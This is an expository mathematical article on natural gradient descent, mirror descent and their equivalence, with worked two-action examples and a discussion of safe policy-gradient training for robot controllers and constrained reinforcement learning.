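# Natural gradient as mirror descent, and its use in safer policy-gradient training

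## Natural gradients, mirror descent and policy search before 2013

Natural gradient descent and mirror descent are two methods for minimising a function in many small steps. The first comes from statistics and the second from convex optimisation. Both are now used in reinforcement learning, where a program improves a controller by running it, scoring the result and adjusting the controller's settings. If the controller drives a physical robot, some settings make the robot fall or swing an arm into a bystander, and a search that ends at a good setting may try several bad ones first.

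In 2013, Thomas, Dabney and colleagues wrote in *Projected Natural Actor-Critic* that a lack of safety guarantees was a common reason engineers avoided natural-gradient methods for real controllers, especially medical ones such as devices that stimulate the muscles of a paralysed arm. Their simplest example is the PID controller, the most widely used control rule in industry. It adds up the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by an adjustable number called a gain. Given a mathematical model of the machine, engineers can work out which gains keep it stable. A program that searches for the best gains should stay within that set throughout the search, but the natural-gradient methods of the time did not guarantee this.

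### Steepest descent and the metric tensor

Take a function $f$ of $n$ adjustable numbers, written as a vector $x$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists how fast $f$ changes as each number changes. Gradient descent starts somewhere and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k \nabla f(x_k),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a small positive step size. Textbooks call $-\nabla f$ the direction of steepest descent, and so it is, provided that length means ordinary Euclidean length. For controller settings that proviso is hard to defend. One gain may multiply an angle and another a velocity, so a step "of length 0.1" mixes quantities in different units. Kakade, in *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), put the complaint this way: the left side of the update has the units of $x$, the right side has the units of $1/x$.

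For example, suppose an engineer rewrites a single setting $x$ as $x = 10z$. The gradient with respect to $z$ is ten times the gradient with respect to $x$, so the step in $z$ is ten times as large, and converted back to $x$ it is a hundred times as large. The function, starting point and step-size parameter are unchanged, but the path is different, so a robot would try a different series of controllers on its hardware.

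The remedy is to define length with a metric tensor, a positive definite matrix $G(x)$ that may vary with $x$. A small step $d$ from $x$ then has squared length $d^\top G(x)\, d$. Positive definite means that this quantity is positive for every nonzero $d$. If $G$ is the identity matrix, it is the squared Euclidean length.

Now look for the step of fixed small length $\varepsilon$ that reduces $f$ the most. For short steps $f(x+d) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top d$, so the problem is to minimise $\nabla f(x)^\top d$ subject to $d^\top G(x)\, d = \varepsilon^2$. Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero:

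$$\nabla f(x) + 2\lambda\, G(x)\, d = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\, G(x)^{-1} \nabla f(x).$$

The length constraint fixes the size of $\lambda$, and only a positive $\lambda$ makes $f$ go down. The best direction is therefore $-G(x)^{-1}\nabla f(x)$. The vector $G(x)^{-1}\nabla f(x)$ is the natural gradient, and natural gradient descent is the update

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k\, G(x_k)^{-1} \nabla f(x_k).$$

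The statistician Amari stated the result as a lemma in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996). His *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998) is the usual reference for the method. Since $G^{-1}$ is positive definite too, a short enough natural gradient step always lowers $f$ unless the gradient is zero. In the example with $x = 10z$, the metric for $z$ is a hundred times the metric for $x$, so the factors cancel and both descriptions produce the same step.

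All this leaves the choice of $G$ open. When $x$ describes a probability distribution $p(y; x)$ over outcomes $y$, the standard choice is the Fisher information matrix, with entries

$$G_{ij}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log p(y;x)}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{\partial \log p(y;x)}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

For example, if a coin lands heads with probability $p$, the log-probability of heads is $\log p$, with derivative $1/p$, and that of tails is $\log(1-p)$, with derivative $-1/(1-p)$. Averaging the squared derivatives over the two outcomes gives the Fisher information, $1/p + 1/(1-p) = 1/(p(1-p))$, which *The information geometry of mirror descent* (Raskutti and Mukherjee, 2013) lists for this case. It is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.99$, so a change of 0.01 in $p$ is about five times as long in the Fisher metric near 0.99 as near 0.5. The coin's behaviour also changes more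 noticeably near 0.99, since going from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the expected number of tails, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 makes little difference.

Amari cites a theorem of information geometry that the Fisher matrix is the only invariant metric on a space of distributions. Invariant here means that the distance between two distributions does not depend on how they are parameterised. He was interested in learning speed rather than safety. He proved that a network trained on each example only once, using the natural gradient with step size $1/t$, is asymptotically as accurate as the best estimator with access to all the examples together.

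### Potentials, duals and mirror descent

Mirror descent comes from convex optimisation, where problems usually have constraints. Farina (2025), in *Projected gradient descent and mirror descent*, notes that plain gradient descent can quickly leave the set of permitted points. The oldest fix is to move back to the nearest permitted point after each step. Nemirovski (2012), in *Tutorial on Mirror Descent*, traces that fix to Shor in 1967 and his own more general scheme to 1979. Beck and Teboulle (2003) credit mirror descent to Nemirovski and Yudin, but their paper, *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, gave it the form most people now see.

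The ingredient that sets one mirror descent method apart from another is the potential, a strictly convex, differentiable function $\psi$. (Papers also call it the proximal function, mirror map or mirror function, and many ask for strong convexity.) Its convex conjugate is

$$\psi^*(y) = \max_x \{x^\top y - \psi(x)\}.$$

At the maximising $x$, the derivative of the bracket is zero, so $y = \nabla\psi(x)$. The maximum changes with $y$ at rate $x$, so $\nabla\psi^*(y) = x$. The two gradient maps are therefore inverses, with $\nabla\psi$ taking a point to the "dual" space of gradients and $\nabla\psi^*$ taking it back.

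A strictly convex function lies above its tangent planes, and the size of the gap makes a useful measure of distance. This gap is the Bregman divergence,

$$D_\psi(x, x') = \psi(x) - \psi(x') - \nabla\psi(x')^\top (x - x').$$

$D_\psi(x,x')$ is zero only when $x = x'$. It is half the squared Euclidean distance when $\psi(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$. For probability vectors, the negative entropy $\psi(x) = \sum_i x_i \log x_i$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. In general $D_\psi(x,x')$ and $D_\psi(x',x)$ differ, so $D_\psi$ is not a distance in the strict sense.

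Mirror descent has two forms. In the minimisation form, with $X$ the set of permitted points,

$$x_{k+1} = \arg\min_{x \in X} \left\{ \nabla f(x_k)^\top x + \frac{1}{\alpha_k} D_\psi(x, x_k) \right\}.$$

The first term rewards movement downhill on a linear approximation of $f$, and the second charges for distance from the current point. In the dual-space form, without constraints for the moment,

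$$x_{k+1} = \nabla\psi^*\big(\nabla\psi(x_k) - \alpha_k \nabla f(x_k)\big).$$

Here the algorithm maps the point into dual space, takes an ordinary gradient step there, and maps the result back.

Without the constraint, the forms agree. The derivative of $D_\psi(x,x_k)$ with respect to $x$ is $\nabla\psi(x) - \nabla\psi(x_k)$, so setting the derivative of the bracket in the minimisation form to zero gives $\nabla\psi(x_{k+1}) = \nabla\psi(x_k) - \alpha_k\nabla f(x_k)$. Applying $\nabla\psi^*$ to both sides gives the dual-space form.

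Constraints add one operation. Let $y$ be the point that the dual-space step produces. If it lies outside $X$, take the point of $X$ with the smallest divergence $D_\psi(x, y)$, the Bregman projection of $y$. Writing out the definition shows that

$$D_\psi(x, y) = D_\psi(x, x_k) + \alpha_k \nabla f(x_k)^\top x + \text{terms without } x,$$

so the projected point also solves the constrained minimisation. The agreement depends on using the same potential for the step and for the projection. Mahadevan, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, name this projection as the device that should keep a learning robot away from dangerous parameter values.

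In a two-action example of mirror descent, let the current probabilities be $(0.5, 0.5)$, the gradient $(1, 0)$ and the step size 1. A plain gradient step gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which is not a probability distribution. With the negative entropy as potential, the dual coordinates are $1 + \log x_i$. The mirror descent step subtracts 1 from the first coordinate, and mapping back gives $(0.18, 0.5)$. For this potential, Bregman projection onto the vectors that sum to one is division by the total, which gives $(0.27, 0.73)$. The potential keeps both probabilities positive however large the step, and the projection makes them sum to one.

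Optimisation researchers also value mirror descent because it scales well. Beck and Teboulle stress that its efficiency depends only mildly on the number of variables. Mahadevan and colleagues report that, for problems over probability vectors such as medical scan reconstruction, mirror descent with a well-chosen potential can beat the Euclidean projected method by a factor of up to $n/\log n$. The literatures on mirror descent and natural gradient descent were largely separate until two papers in 2013 proved equivalences between the methods.

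### Policies and natural actor-critics

Reinforcement learning describes the robot and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s, \theta)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the state might hold the robot's joint angles and velocities, the action might be its motor commands, and the vector $\theta$ might hold the gains, with random noise added to the commands so that the algorithm can explore.

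The aim is to maximise the expected return

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Some authors use the long-run average reward instead. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over after it. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage: how much better it is to take $a$ now than to act as the policy usually would.

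Up to a constant that depends on how one normalises the return, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s, \theta)\, A^\pi(s,a),$$

with $d^\pi(s)$ the frequency with which the policy visits state $s$. An algorithm can estimate this from recorded trials without knowing $P$.

To turn it into a natural gradient one needs a metric, and Kakade proposed the obvious candidate. In every state the policy is a probability distribution over actions, and so has a Fisher information matrix. Averaging these matrices over the states, weighted by $d^\pi$, gives

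$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(a \mid s,\theta)\, \nabla\log\pi(a \mid s,\theta)^\top\right],$$

and $F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla J(\theta)$ is the natural policy gradient. A step that is short in this metric changes the choice of actions only a little in the states that the robot visits now. The metric leaves out how the visiting frequencies will themselves shift. A small change of policy can still send the machine somewhere it has never been.

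Kakade showed how to find the natural gradient by regression, without explicitly estimating and inverting $F$, which can take a lot of computation for a policy with many parameters. He approximated the action values by a linear function $w^\top \nabla\log\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ and chose the weights $w$ that minimise the squared error, averaged over the states and actions that the policy produces. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives $F(\theta)\, w = \nabla J(\theta)$, so the best-fitting weights $w = F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla J(\theta)$ are the natural gradient. An algorithm can therefore fit $w$ by regression and add a multiple of it to the parameters, using the update $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha_k w_k$.

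These algorithms are called natural actor-critics. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the running estimate of how well the policy does. In Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal's *Natural Actor-Critic* (2005), the critic fits $w$ and a value function together in one linear regression. Their episodic version reduces each trial to one equation. The equations have one more unknown than the policy has parameters, so a policy with twelve parameters needs thirteen trials per gradient if the task has no randomness. They used it to teach a robot arm to hit a ball with a bat. Peters and Schaal published the approach in a journal in 2008, also under the title *Natural Actor-Critic*. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues gave the first convergence proofs for natural actor-critics in *Natural actor–critic algorithms* (2009), which presents four algorithms that update after every time step, three of them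 with natural gradients. The critic learns on a faster schedule than the actor, and the parameters converge to a small neighbourhood of the local maxima of average reward if the critic's approximation error is small.

Early experiments gave researchers a reason to use the natural gradient. Kakade tested it on a problem with two states, where staying put earns 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and started with a policy that spent most of its time in the first. The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by how often the policy visits it, so it first reinforced staying in the first state. Visits to the second state became rarer, which slowed learning there further. The share of time spent in the second state fell as low as about one in ten million. The natural gradient reached the optimal policy about ten million times faster. These runs used exact gradients, so they show the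 effect of the geometry without sampling error, but the problem seems chosen to bring out that effect. The natural gradient also did far better than the ordinary one in Tetris, where the gradients were estimated from samples.

Kakade saw his learning curves change when he rescaled the parameters, and attributed this to the averaging over states. Peters and colleagues later proved that the natural policy gradient is independent of the parameterisation under mild conditions, and attributed Kakade's result to steps too large for the linear approximation in their proof. That approximation is exact when the parameters are only rescaled, so their explanation is probably incomplete. Kakade also added a small fixed multiple of the identity matrix to $F$ to keep it invertible, which makes the update depend on the parameters' scale.

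These methods do not constrain the policy search. Thomas and colleagues review earlier work on safety, most of which took a different approach. One walking robot switched to a stabilising controller whenever it left a stable region of states. This does not help when the robot must pass through a region and the actions themselves are dangerous. Risk-sensitive policy search modelled the variance of the return as well as its mean, but it could not guarantee that the robot would avoid any particular region.

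Bhatnagar and colleagues came closest. After each update, their algorithms project the policy parameters back onto a bounded set defined by a list of inequalities, which is formally what the PID example calls for. They included the projection because their convergence proof requires the parameters to stay bounded, but left it out of their experiments, where the parameters stayed bounded anyway. They also did not specify a metric for the projection, although the metric determines which boundary point is nearest when a step lands outside the set.

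### Four meanings of "safe"

The PID example uses one notion of safety, and later work uses at least three others. Papers often call all of them simply "safe", though a controller can satisfy one and badly fail another.

Thomas and colleagues define safety as keeping the policy parameters inside a known region, the safe set. A projection returns the parameters to this set whenever a step leaves it, so the guarantee covers every update, including those in the middle of training, even if the gradient estimates are poor. Someone must specify the region beforehand, from a model or from conservative engineering judgement, and every policy inside it must be harmless. The guarantee covers only the parameter settings, so somebody could still push over a robot with stable gains.

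A different tradition attaches costs to what happens. A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$ and limits $b_i$, and the task is to maximise the expected return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The energy used is the cost, and the battery's charge is the limit. Most methods for constrained decision processes restrict cumulative cost in this way, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The weakness is that the limit applies to the expected cost. If a fall costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a robot that falls in every tenth trial complies, ignoring discounting. The definition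 also doesn't specify whether the limit applies during training or only to the final policy.

People who care about individual trials may prefer to bound the probability of failure per trajectory, requiring that the robot stay in safe states at every step from 0 to $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Replacing this requirement with an average over time lets standard algorithms handle it. However, *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that the averaged condition is necessary but not sufficient for the original one. For example, if trials last 1,000 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, a policy that spends 50 steps of every trial in an unsafe state meets the averaged condition even though every trial fails.

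*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter limit. It assigns $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, the total over $T+1$ steps is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. The probability that a trajectory contains an unsafe step cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most $\delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, this probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of order $\delta T(1-\gamma)$ unless one tightens the constraint further.

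The cost constraint is conservative and can rule out a policy that the probability bound would accept. Suppose a robot falls in one trial out of a hundred and then lies on the floor for the last 300 of 1,000 steps. Its failure probability of 0.01 is well under $\delta = 0.05$, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 3, sixty times the limit.

Under the strictest meaning of safety, no unsafe state ever occurs. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the cumulative cost must stay below its threshold with probability 1, so good trials cannot make up for a bad one. If the threshold is zero, any costly step is a violation. Other formulations impose a condition on every time step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires such constraints to hold even during training, and mentions planetary exploration and healthcare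 as fields where this would be desirable. This requirement is hard to meet with the policies that natural actor-critics usually train for robots, because they add Gaussian noise to the motor commands, which gives some probability to every range of commands, including violent ones. If a violent command can do harm from a state that the robot visits, the noise rules out such a guarantee unless something else filters the commands before they reach the motors.

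## Two proofs of equivalence in 2013, and what each one covers

The two 2013 papers that connected natural gradient descent to mirror descent proved different theorems. Thomas, Dabney and their co-authors give mirror descent a new potential at every step, which makes each step a natural gradient step. Raskutti and Mukherjee keep one potential throughout and show that mirror descent is natural gradient descent in another set of coordinates. This difference is important for safe training because a fixed potential can by itself keep the parameters inside a region, as the entropy keeps probabilities positive. The potentials that Thomas and his colleagues use cannot do this, so their method needs an added constraint.

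### An example with two actions

Suppose a policy faces one state and two actions, and only one of the actions earns a reward, of 1. The policy has a single parameter $p$, the probability of choosing the rewarded action. Its expected reward is $p$, so maximising reward means minimising $f(p) = -p$, whose derivative is $-1$ everywhere. As potential, take the negative entropy of the two probabilities:

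$$\psi(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad \psi'(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \psi''(p) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The first derivative is the log-odds of the rewarded action. The second derivative is the Fisher information of a coin, so one function supplies the geometry for both methods: $\psi$ is the potential for mirror descent and $\psi''$ is the metric for natural gradient descent. With step size $\alpha$, the natural gradient step is

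$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\, p_k(1-p_k),$$

and the mirror step adds $\alpha$ to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} + \alpha.$$

From $p = 0.5$, where the log-odds are 0, the natural gradient step with step size 1 gives $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. The mirror step with the same step size moves the log-odds to 1, so $p = 1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. With step size 3, the natural gradient step gives 1.25, which is not a probability, while the mirror step gives 0.953.

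The mirror step always keeps $p$ between 0 and 1, because every real number is the log-odds of some probability strictly between 0 and 1. It does not enforce any other limit. If an engineer had declared every $p$ above 0.9 unsafe, the mirror step to 0.953 would have ended in the unsafe range.

So the two methods take different steps even when the metric is the second derivative of the potential. Making them agree exactly requires changing either the potential or the coordinates.

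### A new potential at every step

Let $G_k = G(x_k)$ be the metric tensor at the current point. Theorem 5.1 of Thomas and colleagues states that the natural gradient step from $x_k$ is the same as the mirror step with potential

$$\psi_k(x) = \tfrac12\, x^\top G_k\, x.$$

The proof needs the two gradient maps. The first is $\nabla\psi_k(x) = G_k x$. For the second, the conjugate $\psi_k^*(y)$ is the maximum over $x$ of $x^\top y - \tfrac12 x^\top G_k x$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = G_k^{-1}y$, hence $\psi_k^*(y) = \tfrac12 y^\top G_k^{-1} y$ and $\nabla\psi_k^*(y) = G_k^{-1}y$. Now put both maps into the dual-space form of mirror descent:

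$$x_{k+1} = G_k^{-1}\big(G_k x_k - \alpha_k\nabla f(x_k)\big) = x_k - \alpha_k G_k^{-1}\nabla f(x_k).$$

This is the natural gradient step, with no approximation and for any step size.

In the two-action example, the metric at $p = 0.5$ is 4, so the potential is $2p^2$ and the dual coordinate is $4p = 2$. The gradient step raises the dual coordinate to 3, and dividing by 4 gives the new $p = 0.75$. The metric there is $16/3$, so the algorithm builds a new potential, $\tfrac83 p^2$. The dual coordinate of 0.75 is therefore 3 at the end of the first step but 4 at the start of the next.

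The matrix must stay constant within each step. The single function $\tfrac12 x^\top G(x)\,x$ would avoid the rebuilding, but it gives a different update because its gradient has extra terms when $G$ varies with $x$. In the example, that function is $\tfrac12\, p/(1-p)$, and a mirror step of size 1 from 0.5 leads to about 0.59 instead of 0.75.

The Bregman divergence of $\psi_k$ is easy to work out. From the definition,

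$$D_{\psi_k}(x, x_k) = \tfrac12 x^\top G_k x - \tfrac12 x_k^\top G_k x_k - (G_k x_k)^\top (x - x_k).$$

Multiplying out the last term and collecting gives

$$D_{\psi_k}(x, x_k) = \tfrac12 (x-x_k)^\top G_k\, (x-x_k),$$

half the squared length of the step in the current metric. The minimisation form of mirror descent therefore trades progress on the linearised objective against exactly the length that defines the natural gradient. Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2022), in *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient*, reach the equivalence by this route. They fix the metric at an arbitrary point, compute the divergence, and then choose the current point as the place to evaluate the metric.

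The proof does not depend on where $G_k$ comes from. The matrix can be the average Fisher information of a policy or an estimate of it from recorded trials. It can also be the second-derivative matrix of $f$, if that is positive definite, and the step is then a form of Newton's method. The theorem therefore covers every natural actor-critic that follows the true natural gradient for its metric.

This generality has a cost, because convergence results for mirror descent usually assume a single potential. *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness* (2025), for instance, proves for the standard algorithm that the error never rises from one step to the next if the step sizes are suitable. A short calculation shows where such arguments use the fixed potential. If $f$ is convex with minimiser $x^*$, the definition of the Bregman divergence implies that every unconstrained mirror step with step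 size $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\alpha\big(f(x_k) - f(x^*)\big) \le D_\psi(x^*, x_k) - D_\psi(x^*, x_{k+1}) + D_\psi(x_k, x_{k+1}).$$

Add these inequalities over many steps. The divergence to the minimiser after one step cancels the divergence to the minimiser before the next, so only the starting distance and the small final terms remain, and they bound the average error. If the potential changes between steps, the cancellation fails and leaves behind

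$$\tfrac12 (x^*-x_{k+1})^\top (G_{k+1}-G_k)(x^*-x_{k+1}).$$

In the two-action example, the best value is $p = 1$. At the end of the first step, the distance from 0.75 to 1 is 0.125, measured with $G = 4$. At the start of the next step, the policy is the same, but the distance is a third larger, 0.167, because it is now measured with $G = 16/3$.

The same difficulty appears in a bound from *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023). After $k$ steps of mirror descent on random samples, the expected error of the average iterate is at most of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, multiplied by a factor that grows with $\psi(x^*)$, the value of the potential at the solution. If the potential changes at every step, there is no single value of $\psi(x^*)$ to use in the bound.

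Natural gradient descent may still converge, but it needs its own proof. In *On Accelerated Methods in Optimization* (2015), Wibisono and Wilson wrote that any convergence rate for the method was difficult to prove. They claimed only that the method lowers $f$ at each step when $f$ is smooth enough relative to the metric. Bai and colleagues later proved a rate under the further assumptions that $f$ is convex, its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of Euclidean distance, and the Euclidean length of any step is at most $\sqrt{C}$ times its length in the metric. With step size $1/(CL)$, the error after $T$ steps is then at most $2CLR^2/T$, where $R$ is the largest distance, measured in the metric, between the minimiser and any point where $f$ is no higher than at the start.

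Losing the convex theory matters less in policy search, because expected return is rarely a concave function of the policy's parameters and the theory would seldom apply even with a fixed potential. The safety question is whether every update stays in a known region, and that does not depend on convergence.

In the public reviews of the paper by Thomas and colleagues, one reviewer called the work novel but wrote that the relation between natural gradient and mirror descent "seems fairly trivial", and was not sure whether anyone had noticed it before. Thomas and colleagues thanked the reviewers in their reply but did not answer this objection.

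The remark is fair as far as the mathematics goes. The same proof, with $G_k = M_k^{-1}$, shows that any update of the form $x_k - \alpha_k M_k\nabla f(x_k)$ with $M_k$ positive definite is a mirror step, so the theorem establishes nothing specific to the Fisher metric. The authors point out that Duchi and colleagues had already run mirror descent with a quadratic potential that changes over time, though without relating it to natural gradients. The theorem is useful in practice because mirror descent has a standard way to add constraints, and an algorithm designer who knows which potential produces the natural gradient knows how to measure distance when a step leaves the safe set.

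### One potential in dual coordinates

Raskutti and Mukherjee hold the potential $\psi$ fixed and assume it is strictly convex and twice differentiable. The dual coordinates of $x$ are $y = \nabla\psi(x)$, and the objective in these coordinates is $\tilde f(y) = f(\nabla\psi^*(y))$. They prove in Theorem 1 that mirror descent on $f$ with potential $\psi$ is natural gradient descent on $\tilde f$, with the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2\psi^*(y)$ as the metric.

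The proof starts from the mirror step, which in dual coordinates is

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - \alpha_k\nabla f(x_k).$$

This looks like ordinary gradient descent, but $\nabla f(x_k)$ is the gradient with respect to $x$, while the update changes $y$. The chain rule converts one gradient into the other:

$$\nabla\tilde f(y_k) = \nabla^2\psi^*(y_k)\,\nabla f(x_k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla f(x_k) = \big[\nabla^2\psi^*(y_k)\big]^{-1}\nabla\tilde f(y_k).$$

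Substituting gives

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - \alpha_k\big[\nabla^2\psi^*(y_k)\big]^{-1}\nabla\tilde f(y_k),$$

which is the natural gradient step. Again the result is exact for every step size. The proof finds the minimum by setting a derivative to zero, so it covers only steps that no constraint cuts short.

In the two-action example, the dual coordinate $y$ is the log-odds. The conjugate of the negative entropy is $\psi^*(y) = \log(1+e^y)$, and its second derivative, $p(1-p)$, is the metric. The objective in log-odds is $\tilde f(y) = -1/(1+e^{-y})$, with derivative $-p(1-p)$. Dividing this derivative by the metric gives $-1$, so the natural gradient step adds $\alpha$ to the log-odds. Step size 1 gives $p = 0.731$ and step size 3 gives $p = 0.953$, the same as the mirror steps. With two actions, the log-odds are also the natural parameters of a softmax policy, the kind of policy for which later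 work proved an exact equivalence.

Raskutti and Mukherjee describe the dual coordinates as a "dual manifold" with a metric of its own, which can suggest that a second geometry is involved. Lengths are in fact the same in both descriptions. A small change $dp$ in the probability changes the log-odds by $dy = dp/(p(1-p))$, so its squared length in the dual metric is

$$p(1-p)\,dy^2 = \frac{dp^2}{p(1-p)},$$

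the Fisher length of $dp$. The theorem thus relates two coordinate systems for one geometry, and the natural gradient step depends on which of them the algorithm uses.

This is consistent with the independence from parameterisation that Peters and colleagues proved, because their result relies on small steps. Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro show in *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) that with finite steps, neither natural gradient descent nor mirror descent generally follows the same path after a nonlinear change of parameters.

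A third coordinate, $\varphi = 2\arcsin\sqrt p$, also shows that the result of a natural gradient step depends on the coordinate used. In this coordinate the Fisher metric is 1 everywhere, so a straight step follows a geodesic, the curved-space counterpart of a straight line. From $p = 0.5$ with step size 1, the natural gradient step in $\varphi$ gives $p = 0.740$, compared with 0.75 in $p$ and 0.731 in log-odds. The gap between 0.740 and 0.731 shows that mirror descent does not simply follow geodesics, although Gunasekar and her co-authors mention readers who suspected that it does. Geodesic steps do not depend on the coordinates, but Raskutti and Mukherjee note that these steps are extremely hard to compute in general, because each one requires solving a system of second-order differential equations.

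Raskutti and Mukherjee draw three consequences from their theorem. One is that every mirror step follows the direction of steepest descent in the dual coordinates, with $\nabla^2\psi^*$ as the measure of length. Another is that mirror descent inherits the statistical efficiency that Amari proved for the natural gradient. They consider exponential families, which include the distributions of coin flips, Poisson counts and Gaussians with known variance. If an algorithm processes one sample at a time and takes a mirror step on the negative log-probability of the $t$-th sample with step size $1/t$, its estimate asymptotically reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimator can have. Statisticians call such an estimator Fisher efficient.

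The coin shows what this amounts to. Here mirror descent runs in the log-odds, with $\log(1+e^\theta)$ as potential, and its dual coordinate is $p$, the reverse of the arrangement in the two-action example. If $y_t$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is $p_t - y_t$, and the mirror step becomes

$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \frac1t\,(p_t - y_t).$$

After $t$ flips, the estimate is the average of $y_1, \dots, y_t$, so mirror descent computes the fraction of heads. After $T$ flips, that estimate has variance $p(1-p)/T$, which equals the bound. The paper prints the bound with $\nabla^2\psi^*$ where its inverse belongs (in the notation used here, where the original coordinate is the log-odds). For a fair coin, the printed formula gives $4/T$, but the variance of the fraction of heads is $1/(4T)$.

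With that repair, the result is correct but modest. It concerns estimation from independent samples of a fixed distribution, whereas a policy search changes the distribution of its own data with every update. Efficiency in this sense also has no bearing on which policies a robot tries during training.

The third consequence is that the mirror step can take less computation. A direct natural gradient step requires computing the metric tensor, which has a million entries for 1,000 parameters, and then solving a linear system. The equivalent mirror step requires only $\nabla f$ and the two gradient maps, which for an entropy potential are logarithms and exponentials of one coordinate at a time. This saves computation when both maps have closed forms. The saving mattered less for natural actor-critics, since Kakade's regression already finds the natural gradient without inverting the Fisher matrix.

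Bai and colleagues use the theorem differently, to carry their convergence rate for natural gradient descent over to mirror descent. Their proof of that rate requires a convex objective, and after the transfer the objective is $\tilde f$, not $f$. Wibisono and Wilson had warned that a change of coordinates can destroy convexity. In the two-action example, $-p$ is linear in $p$, but as a function of the log-odds it is an S-shaped curve, convex above 0 and concave below. The transferred bound therefore needs convexity in the dual coordinates as an extra assumption.

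The reviewer called only the other paper's result trivial, and that criticism would have less force here. The proof is again a few lines, but the theorem ties a fixed potential to one particular metric, so it does not hold for an arbitrary matrix. Part of the result was already known. As Gunasekar and colleagues point out, researchers since Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983 had derived mirror descent by taking finite steps along a differential equation for the dual coordinates. Raskutti and Mukherjee identified those steps with Amari's natural gradient, which made it possible to move results between the two literatures.

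### Small steps and the natural gradient flow

Without a change of potential or coordinates, the two methods still agree in the limit of small steps, provided that the metric is $G(x) = \nabla^2\psi(x)$. Both then follow the natural gradient flow, the path that solves

$$\dot x(t) = -G(x(t))^{-1}\nabla f(x(t)),$$

where the dot means the rate of change over time. For natural gradient descent this is the update with the step size shrunk to zero. For mirror descent, shrinking the step size gives

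$$\frac{d}{dt}\nabla\psi(x(t)) = -\nabla f(x(t)).$$

By the chain rule the left side is $\nabla^2\psi(x)\,\dot x$, and multiplying by the inverse matrix produces the natural gradient flow.

Wibisono and Wilson explain the agreement by comparing how the two methods measure a step. Mirror descent uses the Bregman divergence. Natural gradient descent uses half the squared length in the metric $\nabla^2\psi(x_k)$, which is the leading term of the divergence for a short step. Gerbelot and colleagues therefore present natural gradient descent as an approximation to mirror descent. In the two-action example, moving from 0.5 to 0.75 has divergence 0.131 and half squared length 0.125. The entropy is not defined at 1.25, but half the squared length of a move there is 1.125. Because this penalty is finite, a large enough step size can outweigh it, and the natural gradient step then leaves the interval.

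Gunasekar and colleagues identify exactly where finite steps differ. During step $k$, natural gradient descent moves along

$$\dot x(t) = -G(x_k)^{-1}\nabla f(x_k),$$

holding both the metric and the gradient at their starting values, so the path is a straight line. Mirror descent moves along

$$\dot x(t) = -G(x(t))^{-1}\nabla f(x_k),$$

where only the gradient keeps its starting value and the metric changes along the way. To prove this, let the dual coordinate travel in a straight line from its old value to its new one:

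$$\nabla\psi(x(t)) = \nabla\psi(x_k) - (t-t_k)\nabla f(x_k),$$

with $t_k$ the time at which the step begins. After a time equal to the step size, the right side is the mirror update. Differentiating both sides gives $\nabla^2\psi(x(t))\,\dot x(t) = -\nabla f(x_k)$, which is the stated path.

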